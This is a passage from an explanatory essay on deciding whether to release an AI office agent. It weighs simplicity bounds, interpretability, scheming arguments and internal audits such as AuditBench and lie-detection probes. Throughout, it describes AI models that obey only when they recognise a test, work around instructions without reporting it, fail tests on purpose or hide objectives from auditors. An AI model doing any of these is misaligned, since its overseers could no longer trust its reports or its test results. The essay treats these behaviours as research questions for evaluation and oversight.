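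If the developer tests the finished model on fresh examples, *L* drops out of the formula. With a million such examples, the gap is at most about 0.001, however large the model is. So the size of the office agent's network doesn't affect what its 149 trials show, as long as nobody used those trials to choose or adjust the agent.

Suppose the engineers tried 1,000 versions of the system prompt on the test and kept one that passed every trial. Recording which version they kept takes about 10 bits, and each version gets a thousandth of the 5% allowance for error. By the same reasoning as before, the company would need 491 trials without a failure, instead of 149, to make the same claim about the agent.

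### Bounds for language models

The bound was long useless for language models because storing their parameters takes so many bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reported the first bounds for such models that beat random guessing, but the models had to be so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues improved on this by counting tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents, which makes *n* much larger. They guaranteed that a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters picks the wrong next token at most 47.5% of the time, whereas random guessing is almost always wrong. The guarantee covers only the contexts in their data, with the next token drawn afresh. The limit was worse for the version with 70 billion parameters, at 58.3%, because its description was longer.

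Qiu and colleagues describe large models in far fewer bits by recording the course of training instead of the final parameters. A student model keeps proposing its own training examples, a teacher model picks among them, and the code records only the picks, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. Measured this way, larger models need fewer bits than smaller ones to perform equally well. The code describes only the student, though, and finding its length requires running this training. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also derives a description length from the course of training and uses it to bound the error.

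These results help explain why the success of very large networks doesn't refute the Occam bound. The bound is an upper limit on error, so a model with a long description may do well without a guarantee from the bound. A model with many parameters may also have a short description. Wilson's example is a polynomial with powers up to 150, trained with a penalty that grows for higher powers. It could fit almost anything, but when the data is simple, the fitted curve is simple too. He thinks large networks have a similar mild bias toward simple solutions.

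The most useful result for the office company concerns monitors. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) makes extremely small changes to models that already judge whether text is safe. In an 8-billion-parameter judge, the smallest kind of change takes only 80 bits. By the formula above, an 80-bit change fitted to 10,000 labelled examples has a gap of at most about 0.05. The rest of the judge doesn't count towards *L* because it existed beforehand, but its original training must not have included those examples.

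The guarantee no longer holds if the company changes the agent's model or system prompt, or if users start making different kinds of requests. Because the bound is based on test behaviour, it also doesn't cover the agent's behaviour in clients' offices if the agent acts differently there. A model that can be described briefly can still behave badly, for example if it follows the rule "Finish the task whatever anyone tells you".

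### Models that people can read

A simple model might also be safer because people can read it and find its mistakes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Many developers instead build a model nobody can read and then add a simpler explanation of it. Rudin objects that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead.

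Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It draws on more than 100 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. She reports that a few rules about age, sex and past offences predict reoffending about as accurately. A defendant could check those rules against his own record, but errors in the data behind a COMPAS score are hard to find.

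Rudin argues that a readable model usually doesn't have to be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. Such data are often noisy, so many different models do about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Parr supported this with experiments on many datasets. But this isn't always true. In *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that large collections of decision trees tend to beat neural networks on tables. That is a reason not to use a neural network on such data, but hundreds of trees are also hard to read.

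Language models seem to lose more capability when they are made readable. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that removing most of the connections in small language models made them easier to understand but less capable for their size. Making the models larger improved the trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of active connections.

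People don't always understand interpretable models better than black boxes. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues tested models for two public policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and how well people understood a model. People understood the supposedly interpretable models no better than the black boxes, perhaps because the extra information confused them.

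Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, doubt that simplicity can decide between the two kinds of model. A black box is more complicated inside, but someone who uses only its predictions doesn't have to believe any theory about what lies behind the data, so in that sense she assumes less. This is a fair objection to a general preference for simplicity, but it is weaker against Rudin, whose case depends largely on whether people can find errors, which researchers can test.

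The office company can't write a short list of rules for answering a secretary's email, so it can't follow Rudin's advice for the whole agent, but it can for some decisions. For example, it could use a few written rules to decide which expense claims to pay automatically, and use the language model only to read the receipts. An employee could then see which rule had blocked her claim.

### Whether training favours simple goals

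Some people use simplicity to predict what a model is trying to do, because they think training favours simple solutions. There is some evidence for this. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* describes research in which a language model's predictions early in training mostly reflect how common each word is, and later reflect common pairs of words, then common triples. But these are patterns in text, and training could favour simple patterns without favouring simple goals.

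In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith worries about schemers, models that behave well in training only because this will help them pursue some other goal later. He examines an argument that training might favour schemers if it favours simple goals. Almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, could give a model a reason to scheme. A model that sincerely wants what its developers want needs a more particular goal, which may be complicated.

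Carlsmith suspects that the simplicity advantage is small. A capable model already has concepts for the things its developers care about, so pointing to a complicated goal may take little more information than pointing to a simple one. A schemer also has to work out that it should behave well for now, and this reasoning may count against it in training. Someone could also use simplicity to argue against scheming, since "do what the user asks" is simpler than "pursue something else, and do what the user asks until it is safe to stop". Carlsmith still puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently capable, goal-directed models trained by standard methods.

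Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this kind of reasoning in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They mainly dispute a related argument, that scheming is likely because so many more goals lead to it than to honest good behaviour. By the same reasoning, they reply, neural networks couldn't generalise, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. Yet trained networks generalise well. They object that the simplicity argument treats a goal as something a network stores separately, which training could replace with a simpler one. They think a goal is a loose description of what the whole network does, so the simplicity of the goal alone matters little.

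The reply to the counting argument is convincing, because training clearly doesn't select at random among all the functions that fit the data. But the reply doesn't show what training selects instead. A schemer would also do well on new examples that resembled its training, so generalising well to them isn't evidence against scheming. The objection to goal slots is harder to judge, because it depends on how networks represent goals, which researchers don't yet understand well.

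### Simple in which language?

All these arguments also need a way to measure simplicity, and there are several. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of things an explanation assumes to exist, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. The paper warns that these measures may rank explanations differently. For example, one explanation of the office agent might assume a single drive, to finish tasks, with a long list of exceptions. Another might assume two drives, to finish tasks and to obey, and need only a sentence. The first assumes fewer things, but the second is shorter.

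Description length also depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every green emerald anyone has seen supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Similarly, an agent could be called "tame" if it follows instructions in tests and works around them everywhere else. "The agent is tame" is as short as "the agent is obedient" and fits all 149 trials equally well.

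*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) describes an even more general trick. Anyone can define a quantity Ξ that is zero exactly when all of a theory's assumptions hold, and then state the whole theory as Ξ = 0. Scorzato's solution is to count only formulations whose basic quantities people can measure directly, with an ordinary margin of error, which usually rules out Ξ. It arguably rules out "tame" too, because a reviewer checking whether a run was tame would need to know both what the agent did and whether it was in a test.

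This may be a good account of how scientists choose theories, which is all Scorzato intends. He deliberately doesn't try to show that simpler theories are more likely to be right, but the reviewers need a probability. It also matters how easily the agent's network can represent a rule, and a rule's English wording is a poor guide to that. A network that already has internal patterns associated with recognising tests, as Mythos Preview does, might learn "obey in tests" almost as easily as "obey".

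Even a small difference in simplicity could matter. Suppose the agent either always obeys or obeys only in tests, and each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves that rule's probability. If "obey only in tests" takes 5 more bits to describe than "always obey", its probability is about 3%, and if it takes 10 more, about 0.1%. The company's 1% limit falls between these figures, and nobody knows how to count the bits or whether training halves the probability for each one. So the reviewers can't use simplicity to estimate how likely the agent is to have the fault.

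### Short arguments

A shorter safety argument can reduce argument doubt, the chance that the argument itself is unsound. If an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 0.2% chance of being wrong, argument doubt is about 2%. With three such steps, it is about 0.6%, which would be just low enough for the agent to meet the company's limit even on the worst-case calculation if it had also passed a second, independent test. Reviewers can also check each step of a shorter argument more closely. In 40 hours, they can spend four hours on each of ten steps, but only one on each of forty.

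An argument's being shorter counts in its favor only if it needs fewer assumptions, since an author can easily shorten an argument by hiding them. Google DeepMind's scheming case had only two premises, which probably made its weakest claim easier for the outside reviewers to find, but it also left key terms undefined.

The office company could shorten its case to "the agent passed a well-designed test, so it is fit for release". This repeats Scorzato's trick, with "well-designed" in place of Ξ. "Well-designed" has to include the claim that an accidental fault would show up in tests as often as a planted one, and the company couldn't answer doubts about that claim.

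For each claim dropped from an argument, reviewers can ask whether the release would still be reasonable if that claim were false. If it wouldn't be, the argument still depends on the claim, and the author should put it back. The guard on outgoing email passes this check fairly well, because users would still see each email before it went out even if the test were poor at exposing faults. But the guard depends on users reading what they confirm, so the company has to include that claim too.

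A good argument may also need to be longer, because a second line of reasoning from different evidence can reduce the overall doubt if either line would be enough to support the conclusion on its own. But two lines of reasoning by the same team may share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

### Evidence of safety and aids to checking

A short safety case is easier to check, but it isn't evidence that the agent is safe, because its length doesn't affect whether the agent has the fault. A readable model is also easier to check, though it may still follow a bad rule, even one that anyone can see. Brevity and readability can still affect the decision, because the reviewers' 1.2% figure comes from reasoning that could be wrong, but they help only if somebody does the checking.

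Simplicity can be evidence that a system is safe, because a simpler system has fewer ways to fail. But the company has to consider what it removed to make the system simpler. Removing the monitor, for example, would simplify the system but probably lead to more harm.

A short description of the model is evidence only that its error rate on the examples used to choose it will roughly hold for more examples of the same kind. This evidence adds nothing when the developer has enough fresh examples to test the finished model properly.

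The simplicity of a hypothesis would be evidence if the reviewers knew which rules training tends to produce. For now, simplicity is more useful for deciding what to investigate next. If "obey only in tests" would be a simple rule for a network that recognises tests, the company should find out whether its network recognises them.

The office company should probably add the email guard despite the added complexity, because it protects users even if the reviewers are wrong about the model.

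## Weighing explanatory understanding

Suppose the engineers have two explanations of why the office agent behaved well in all 149 trials. One is that it learned in training to stop and ask whenever an instruction prevents it from finishing a task. The other is that the test software displayed a warning at every forbidden step, and the agent had learned to stop at warnings. Both explanations fit the results, but they imply different behavior for a client whose calendar program shows no warnings. An engineer who knew which was right could predict what the agent would do there without running it.

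Explanatory understanding means knowing why a system behaves as it does, well enough to predict its behaviour under changed conditions. A good test record supports predictions only about conditions like those in the tests, and it doesn't show which differences matter. Understanding can also count against a release, since an engineer who learns that an agent depends on warnings should trust its clean record less. A mistaken explanation may be worse than none, because it makes people confident about conditions they haven't tested.

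### Hubinger's proposal

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that evaluations should cover how well developers understand their models, as well as how the models behave. He was mainly worried about deception. A capable model may try to evade tests for it, and detecting it gets harder as models improve. He thought it could be more practical to check the developer's reasons for believing that training had produced a safe model.

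The demands would rise with the model's abilities, so a developer would have to show much more understanding of a model that could run a cyberattack than of one that sorts photographs. Hubinger wanted to keep behavioural tests, which can catch many other failures. He also expected the public to find the requirement reasonable, because other industries don't normally deploy powerful systems they don't understand.

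The proposal's main difficulty, which Hubinger acknowledged, is that nobody knows how to measure understanding. In one existing method, causal scrubbing, researchers say which parts of a network matter for some behaviour, replace the activity in the other parts with activity from different inputs, and check whether the behaviour survives. But a claim that the whole network matters would explain nothing and still pass, because it leaves nothing to replace.

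Another possible measure is how well developers can predict, in writing, what a model will do in new conditions before anyone runs it there. Predicting well is close to what understanding means here, but a developer could also do it just by having watched many similar models. Testers can also score only predictions about conditions they can create before the release.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) suggest judging explanations of neural networks by whether they enable concrete decisions outside interpretability research. The office company could apply this by asking, before it pays for an explanation, which finding would make it withhold the agent. If no finding would, the work may be good science but doesn't belong in the safety case. People can also act on a false explanation, so Orgad and colleagues include validation in their definition of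 actionability.

### Judging an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its explanations can conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that studied the same mathematical task and proposed incompatible mechanisms, though both explanations seemed valid.

On one account, a valid explanation of a neural network must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. "The agent is obedient" fails because it describes no causal chain. Valid explanations are then compared by their virtues, several of which are defined mathematically on this account.

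An explanation's accuracy is the probability it assigns to the data used to construct it, and its fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to later data. A list of everything the agent did in its trials would have perfect accuracy and no fruitfulness. Fruitfulness matters more for a release decision, but reviewers cannot calculate it until the later data arrive, so they need explanatory virtues they can check beforehand.

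One of these is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. For an explanation *E* with accuracy Acc(*E*) and complexity *k*(*E*), Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the score

log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. Suppose the engineers say that the agent always stops to ask, but then find one run where the user typed in capitals and the agent didn't stop. They could add "except when the user types in capitals". If this exception takes 10 bits to state and the score uses base-2 logarithms, adding it raises the score only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. If the original explanation gave such a run a probability of one in 500, the exception isn't worth adding. A second such run would make it worth adding, because the original explanation would give the two runs together a probability of only one in 250,000.

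Another virtue is co-explanation, which measures how the probability an explanation gives to all the results jointly compares to the product of the probabilities it gives to each. Suppose an explanation gives even odds that the agent stops at every obstacle or at none. Each of ten good runs then has a probability of one half, and the product of those probabilities is 1 in 1,024. But the probability of all ten occurring together is also one half, which is 512 times as high. An explanation like this lets reviewers learn about the agent's behavior with calendars from its behavior with email.

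Ayonrinde and Jaburi find weaknesses in the most popular methods. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into many features, each meant to match one recognisable concept. Some of these features have little effect on what the network does, so researchers can adjust them freely to fit the data. Circuit analysis traces which components produce a particular behaviour, but usually covers one behaviour at a time. Finding the circuit that makes the office agent stop at a warning wouldn't show what the agent does when two managers disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful about compact proofs, which directly reward accuracy and simplicity.

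### Compact proofs

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum level of performance. Running the network on every possible input would establish its accuracy exactly, but this usually takes far too long. At the other extreme, guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0% takes no work. A person who understands the network should be able to skip most of the inputs and still guarantee a fairly high accuracy. The length of the proof and how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy together measure how much the person understands.

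Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each took four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs right.

The networks all used much the same method. A transformer's attention step sets how much weight each part of the input gets. Here it gave each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number smaller by one. The network then copied the numbers roughly in proportion to their weights, so its output was nearly always the largest number.

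This explanation shortens the proof. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network can't get a mixed sequence wrong if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues could therefore check only the simpler sequences. They shortened the proof further by simplifying parts of the calculation and assuming the worst case for whatever they left out.

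| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignore the fact that some quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs are about equally long, but the one that uses more knowledge of the network guarantees twice the accuracy. Across the 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network. Among some proofs of the same type, the guarantee was also closer to the network's actual accuracy when the network fitted the explanation better. The network almost never fails, and the guarantee is only 70.2% because of what the proof leaves unexplained.

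Small errors make this method hard to scale. A proof has to assume that the unexplained leftovers in each part of a network combine in the worst way, even if they mostly cancel in practice. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the rule for a network with many layers. If a layer can magnify a difference by at most *K*, the error bound after that layer is *K* times the previous bound plus the new error the layer adds. If *K* is 2 and each layer adds one unit of error, the bound reaches 1,023 units after ten layers.

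Researchers have also had to write a proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes building proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of many layers with one shared set of features. Most of its experiments use a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 200 times as large. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer but not for the whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which offers guarantees about circuits, likewise depends on verification software that can't yet handle state-of-the-art models well.

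A compact proof about the office agent would be very valuable, because it would cover inputs that nobody had run, and recognising a test wouldn't help the agent. But the proof would need an exact definition of what counts as working around an instruction, whereas a task like "output the largest number" needs no interpretation. It would also need a description of what real mailboxes contain. For now, compact proofs are a good standard for understanding, but they can't supply evidence for a release like this one.

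### Audits with access to a model's internals

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of a fault without explaining how the whole model works. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues, teams searched for a model's hidden objective, and the only team that failed had no access to the weights or training data. Looking inside the model may have helped the other teams, but the result doesn't show how much, because they could also prompt the model and search its training data as well as examine its internals with sparse autoencoders.

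In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues separated these contributions by giving their AI auditor one extra tool at a time. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which needed no access to the target model's internals, used a helper model to write many openings for the target to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0%.

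The internal tools helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and had only the weaker training against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Steering models towards honesty was especially harmful, and cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the auditor wasted time on false leads.

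This is discouraging, because people most want internal access for models that conceal things well. The result may partly reflect the auditor's limits. In one case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming competitions. This was a strong clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles instead. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an exercise in which auditors without internal access couldn't identify models that were failing tests on purpose.

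*Pando* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with such comparisons. An auditor who uses an internal tool may ask better questions, and the tool then gets credit for information that anyone could have obtained by asking. When the models in this benchmark truthfully explained their own behaviour, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. The office company can't count on truthful explanations, because the suspected fault includes leaving things out of reports.

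*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps show when prompting is likely to reveal a model's faults. It used an AI auditor to look for biases planted in medical models. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often the auditor found it without tools for inspecting the model's internals (correlation 0.79). So prompting may be weakest for faults that a model tends not to mention, such as using a workaround without saying so.

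The best evidence that internal access helps comes from lie detection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained detectors on transcripts from four language models and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest answer (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' hidden layers, the detectors averaged 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they averaged 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, although detectors for Mistral kept improving with deeper access.

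An auditor might therefore need only limited access to a model's internals, which a developer may be more willing to grant. But such detectors learn from examples, and the office company has no examples of the real fault. It would have to train the detector on copies with planted faults and hope that an accidental fault looks similar inside the network. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, because such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model.

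### The 53-point gap

People may be able to find a problem inside a model without being able to fix it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this with 400 medical messages, half written by a doctor and half from real patients. Of these, 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, treated only 65 of the hazards (45.1%) as urgent. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise hazards from the model's internal activity, and it reached an AUROC of 98.2%. They describe the difference between the two results as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

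The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other is misleading. The 45.1% is a detection rate, whereas the 98.2% is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous message above a random harmless one. A model could rank every message perfectly and still miss half the hazards if its threshold for flagging them were too high. The scoring software also relied on particular keywords and missed some of the model's warnings. With better software, the detection rate rose to 72.9%, and the same subtraction would give about 25 points.

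The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. Two-thirds of the doctor's messages described hazards, compared with 6% of the real ones. A probe that could tell only which set a message came from would already have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe probably learned something about hazards, but perhaps less than the 98.2% suggests.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about such gaps. It traced a correct verdict from a model's internal activity towards its answer and found that the verdict could be recovered at every level of access until the last step, where the model answered yes every time. In such a case the information isn't really hidden, and an auditor may not need deep access to recover it.

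Basu and colleagues' attempts to correct the errors are more informative. They tried four methods of changing a model's internal activity while it ran. The first used Steerling-8B, which has built-in medical concepts that people can adjust, and the other three used Qwen.

| Method | Missed hazards it corrected | Correct detections it spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
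| Strengthening features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting the activity at one layer, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering towards the pattern seen in correct detections, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting random concepts worked about as well as adjusting the relevant ones. The sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards, yet strengthening the top 20 changed nothing. Even the best method left 76% of the errors uncorrected. The study covered only one task and two small models, but it is good evidence that people can't yet rely on repairing a model this way during use.

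A release decision depends more on detection than on repair. If a probe reliably showed that the office agent was concealing something, the company could withhold the agent without knowing how to fix it. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. But a probe provides very little understanding. It can show that information is present in the network without explaining why the model fails to use it, so it doesn't help much in predicting what the model will do in new conditions.

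### An internal audit of the office agent

Suppose the office company orders a separate internal audit, and its reviewers estimate that the audit would detect the fault in 50% of faulty agents and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. Of the reviewers' 10,000 imaginary agents, 8,650 passed the first test, including 100 with the fault. If the audit's errors are independent of the first test's, 50 of those faulty agents and 7,695 sound ones would also pass the audit. A clean audit would therefore lower the probability of the fault from 1.2% to 0.65%, which is below the company's 1% limit.

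The result depends heavily on the audit being independent of the first test. The audit would detect 250 of the original 500 faulty agents, but the first test had already caught 400 of the 500. If all 250 were among those 400, the audit would catch none of the remaining 100. The probability that an agent with a clean result is faulty would then be about 1.3%, slightly higher than before the audit, because the audit would still remove some sound agents by mistake. To bring the probability below the limit, the audit has to catch at least 23 of the 100.

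The audit and the first test could easily make the same error. Suppose the auditors look for signs of concealment in the agent's internal activity during the original 149 trials. A faulty agent that behaved well because it recognised the trials may have had nothing to conceal, so the audit would miss the fault for the same reason the first test did. The auditors would do better to look for signs that recognising a test affects what the agent does, or to examine the agent on tasks from the company's own offices.

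The company can partly check for independence by making copies of the agent that have the fault but pass the first test. If the audit caught 10 of 20 such copies, the company could be 95% confident that it catches at least 30% of them, which would lower the probability to about 0.9%. However, planted faults may not resemble accidental ones.

The 50% estimate may also be too high. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. At 22%, even a fully independent audit would leave the office agent almost exactly at the limit. The comparison is imperfect because the company knows what kind of fault to look for, while the AuditBench auditor didn't.

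### Reliability without understanding

Some philosophers think people don't need to understand a system before relying on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that carefully testing a medical system's accuracy at its intended task matters more than explaining how it works. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. These examples also count against Hubinger's claim that other industries don't deploy what they don't understand.

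Medicine also shows that a plausible mechanism can mislead. Doctors used to give some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. This reasoning seemed sound until a large trial in the late 1980s found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

But an AI system, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. A developer can also change a model every month, whereas human bodies change slowly. London's argument is strongest for a system that does one narrow task, such as reading X-rays, where doctors can later check whether the answers were right. It is weaker for an agent that meets new situations every day and reports on its own work.

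*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends a general theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow its inner workings. A reliable algorithm has a propensity to produce true outputs most of the time across an appropriate range of cases, not just a record of having done so.

Evidence of this propensity comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which cover the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and its acceptance by a competent community. People trust microscopes on similar grounds. They know that the makers used the laws of optics and that trained observers can check what they see, so a user doesn't need to understand the lenses.

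Durán's example shows why accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and it scored about 95%. Durán argues that this result gives nobody a reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because no sound scientific practice supports judging criminality from faces. He also thinks examining the network wouldn't help, since it would only show how the network reached its answer. This seems too strong, because finding that the network was responding to facial expressions or clothing would be a good reason to distrust it.

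In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the limit on how much people can learn from a model is usually a lack of evidence linking it to the world, not the model's complexity. A network that recognises skin cancer can be useful even if it is opaque, because doctors already have good evidence that the look of a mole is connected with cancer. The face classifier lacks comparable evidence that faces are connected with crime.

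Sullivan writes about scientific understanding, but her point also applies to deployment. A complete account of the office agent's network wouldn't show whether secretaries give instructions the way the testers did, or whether they read what they confirm. The company has to study offices to learn that. An explanation of the network can only show what the agent will do under certain conditions, and the reviewers also need to know how often those conditions will occur.

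### How reliability expires

Reliability has to be established before anyone can appeal to it, and Hatherley (2025) objects in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that this is often difficult. A diagnostic system might be more reliable than doctors across the population but less reliable for patients with a particular disease, and it may be unclear which comparison should count. The office agent could similarly do better than human assistants on average but worse at small firms with unusual procedures.

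A good record can also go out of date. Hatherley describes how a system's performance can fall when conditions change. For example, if a celebrity announces she has a rare illness, many more people may ask their doctors about it, and a system trained on earlier patients may handle them badly. The office agent's performance could fall in the same way if its clients changed their expenses software.

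Developers can respond by updating the system, but an update may cause new errors. Users may also be unable to tell how or why the system's behaviour has changed, which Hatherley calls update opacity. This matters because people learn when to rely on a system by working with it. A secretary who has learned that the agent always asks before moving a meeting may stop checking her calendar. If an update makes it ask less often, she could miss several meetings before she notices.

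An engineer who understood why the agent asks could say whether a particular update was likely to affect this behavior. Without that understanding, the company has to repeat its tests after every change that might matter. But retraining the network may make the explanation out of date as well as the test results, and checking the explanation could take longer than running another 149 trials.

### The open-box argument

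In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), Doboszewski and Elder defend opaque methods more cautiously. Astronomers photograph black holes by combining signals from radio telescopes around the world, but the data are so sparse that many different images would fit them. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers should trust an opaque machine-learning method here only if other methods independently check its results, in which case there is little need to understand how it works internally. They still consider some opacity harmful, such as astronomers' limited understanding of the simulations they use for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

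This condition applies differently to different parts of the office agent's work. The software around the agent can keep its own log of the agent's actions, so the company can check every report against it. The company has no comparable way to check in advance what the agent will do in a live mailbox. It therefore has little need to understand how the agent writes its reports, but could learn a lot from understanding when the agent ignores instructions.

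Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that evidence about a model's internals should not decide whether anyone may deploy it. They accept that such evidence is useful, but think it is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors the system or answers for its mistakes. They compare AI systems with surgeons. A hospital doesn't need a theory of a surgeon's brain, because it can rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to stop her operating.

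They add that a model's abilities can vary greatly between similar tasks, so permission should apply to a particular use. In one experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one task beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. They propose a measure called Verification Coverage to report whether a deployment has the necessary checks.

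The comparison with surgeons is helpful but incomplete. Konrad and colleagues intend it as a point about institutions, but those institutions work partly because surgeons are people. A surgeon fears losing her licence, and her colleagues have a fair idea of what might tempt her to lie. She also can't make the same mistake in a thousand hospitals on one morning. Nobody knows whether the threat of being withdrawn from use has any comparable effect on an AI model, and if it did, the model might hide its mistakes.

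Konrad and colleagues also cite the 53-point gap as evidence that understanding may not lead to action. The study that found the gap supports this for attempts to correct a model during use, but it didn't test whether a good explanation helps people decide about a release. The institutions that Konrad and colleagues recommend also don't always exist. They report that only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices that the American regulator approved included a prospective study of the device after its release.

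Hubinger wanted evidence of understanding alongside behavioural tests, and more of it as models became more capable, so his proposal isn't quite the fallacy they describe. His approach seems about right. The office company can reasonably release an agent it only partly understands if users see each email before it goes out and staff can undo its other mistakes. The case for demanding understanding is much stronger for a model that could get past its monitors and do irreversible harm, because independent checks may fail and the developer may withdraw the model too late. Nobody currently understands a large model that well, so strictly requiring this would stop developers from releasing such models.

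### Explanations after the fact

A company that can't explain its agent may be tempted to offer plausible reasons instead, either by asking the agent why it took each action or by training a second model to supply them. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen criticise this practice in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). They argue that people who ask for the reasons behind a decision receive a story that another algorithm produced afterwards. The story may match the decision without describing how the system reached it, so people may trust the system more without understanding it better.

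The criticism, which is close to Cynthia Rudin's, is convincing for explanations that nobody has checked against the system. It is weaker against a mechanistic explanation that researchers have tested by changing the network and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted. A simplified explanation could still help an engineer decide what to test next, as long as she doesn't treat it as evidence that the agent is safe.

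Written reasons from the office agent could do harm. If the agent worked around an instruction, left that out of its report, and explained the rest sensibly, a busy secretary might be less likely to notice the omission. A plain list of the agent's actions, compiled by the surrounding software, would help her more, even without explanations.

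## Reaching the decision and revising it

The office agent has passed its 149 trials and an internal audit. If the two checks would miss the fault for unrelated reasons, the probability that the agent has it is about 0.65%, which is below the company's 1% limit. But the argument behind that figure could be wrong, and the company has options besides releasing the agent to everyone or abandoning it.

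### The options and the cost of waiting

| Choice | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Release for the whole claimed use | The risk stays below the limit even after allowing for doubt about the argument |
| Release for fewer uses or users | Most of the possible harm comes from a few functions or a few kinds of user |
| Release in stages | The main doubt concerns real use, and people could notice and undo early harm |
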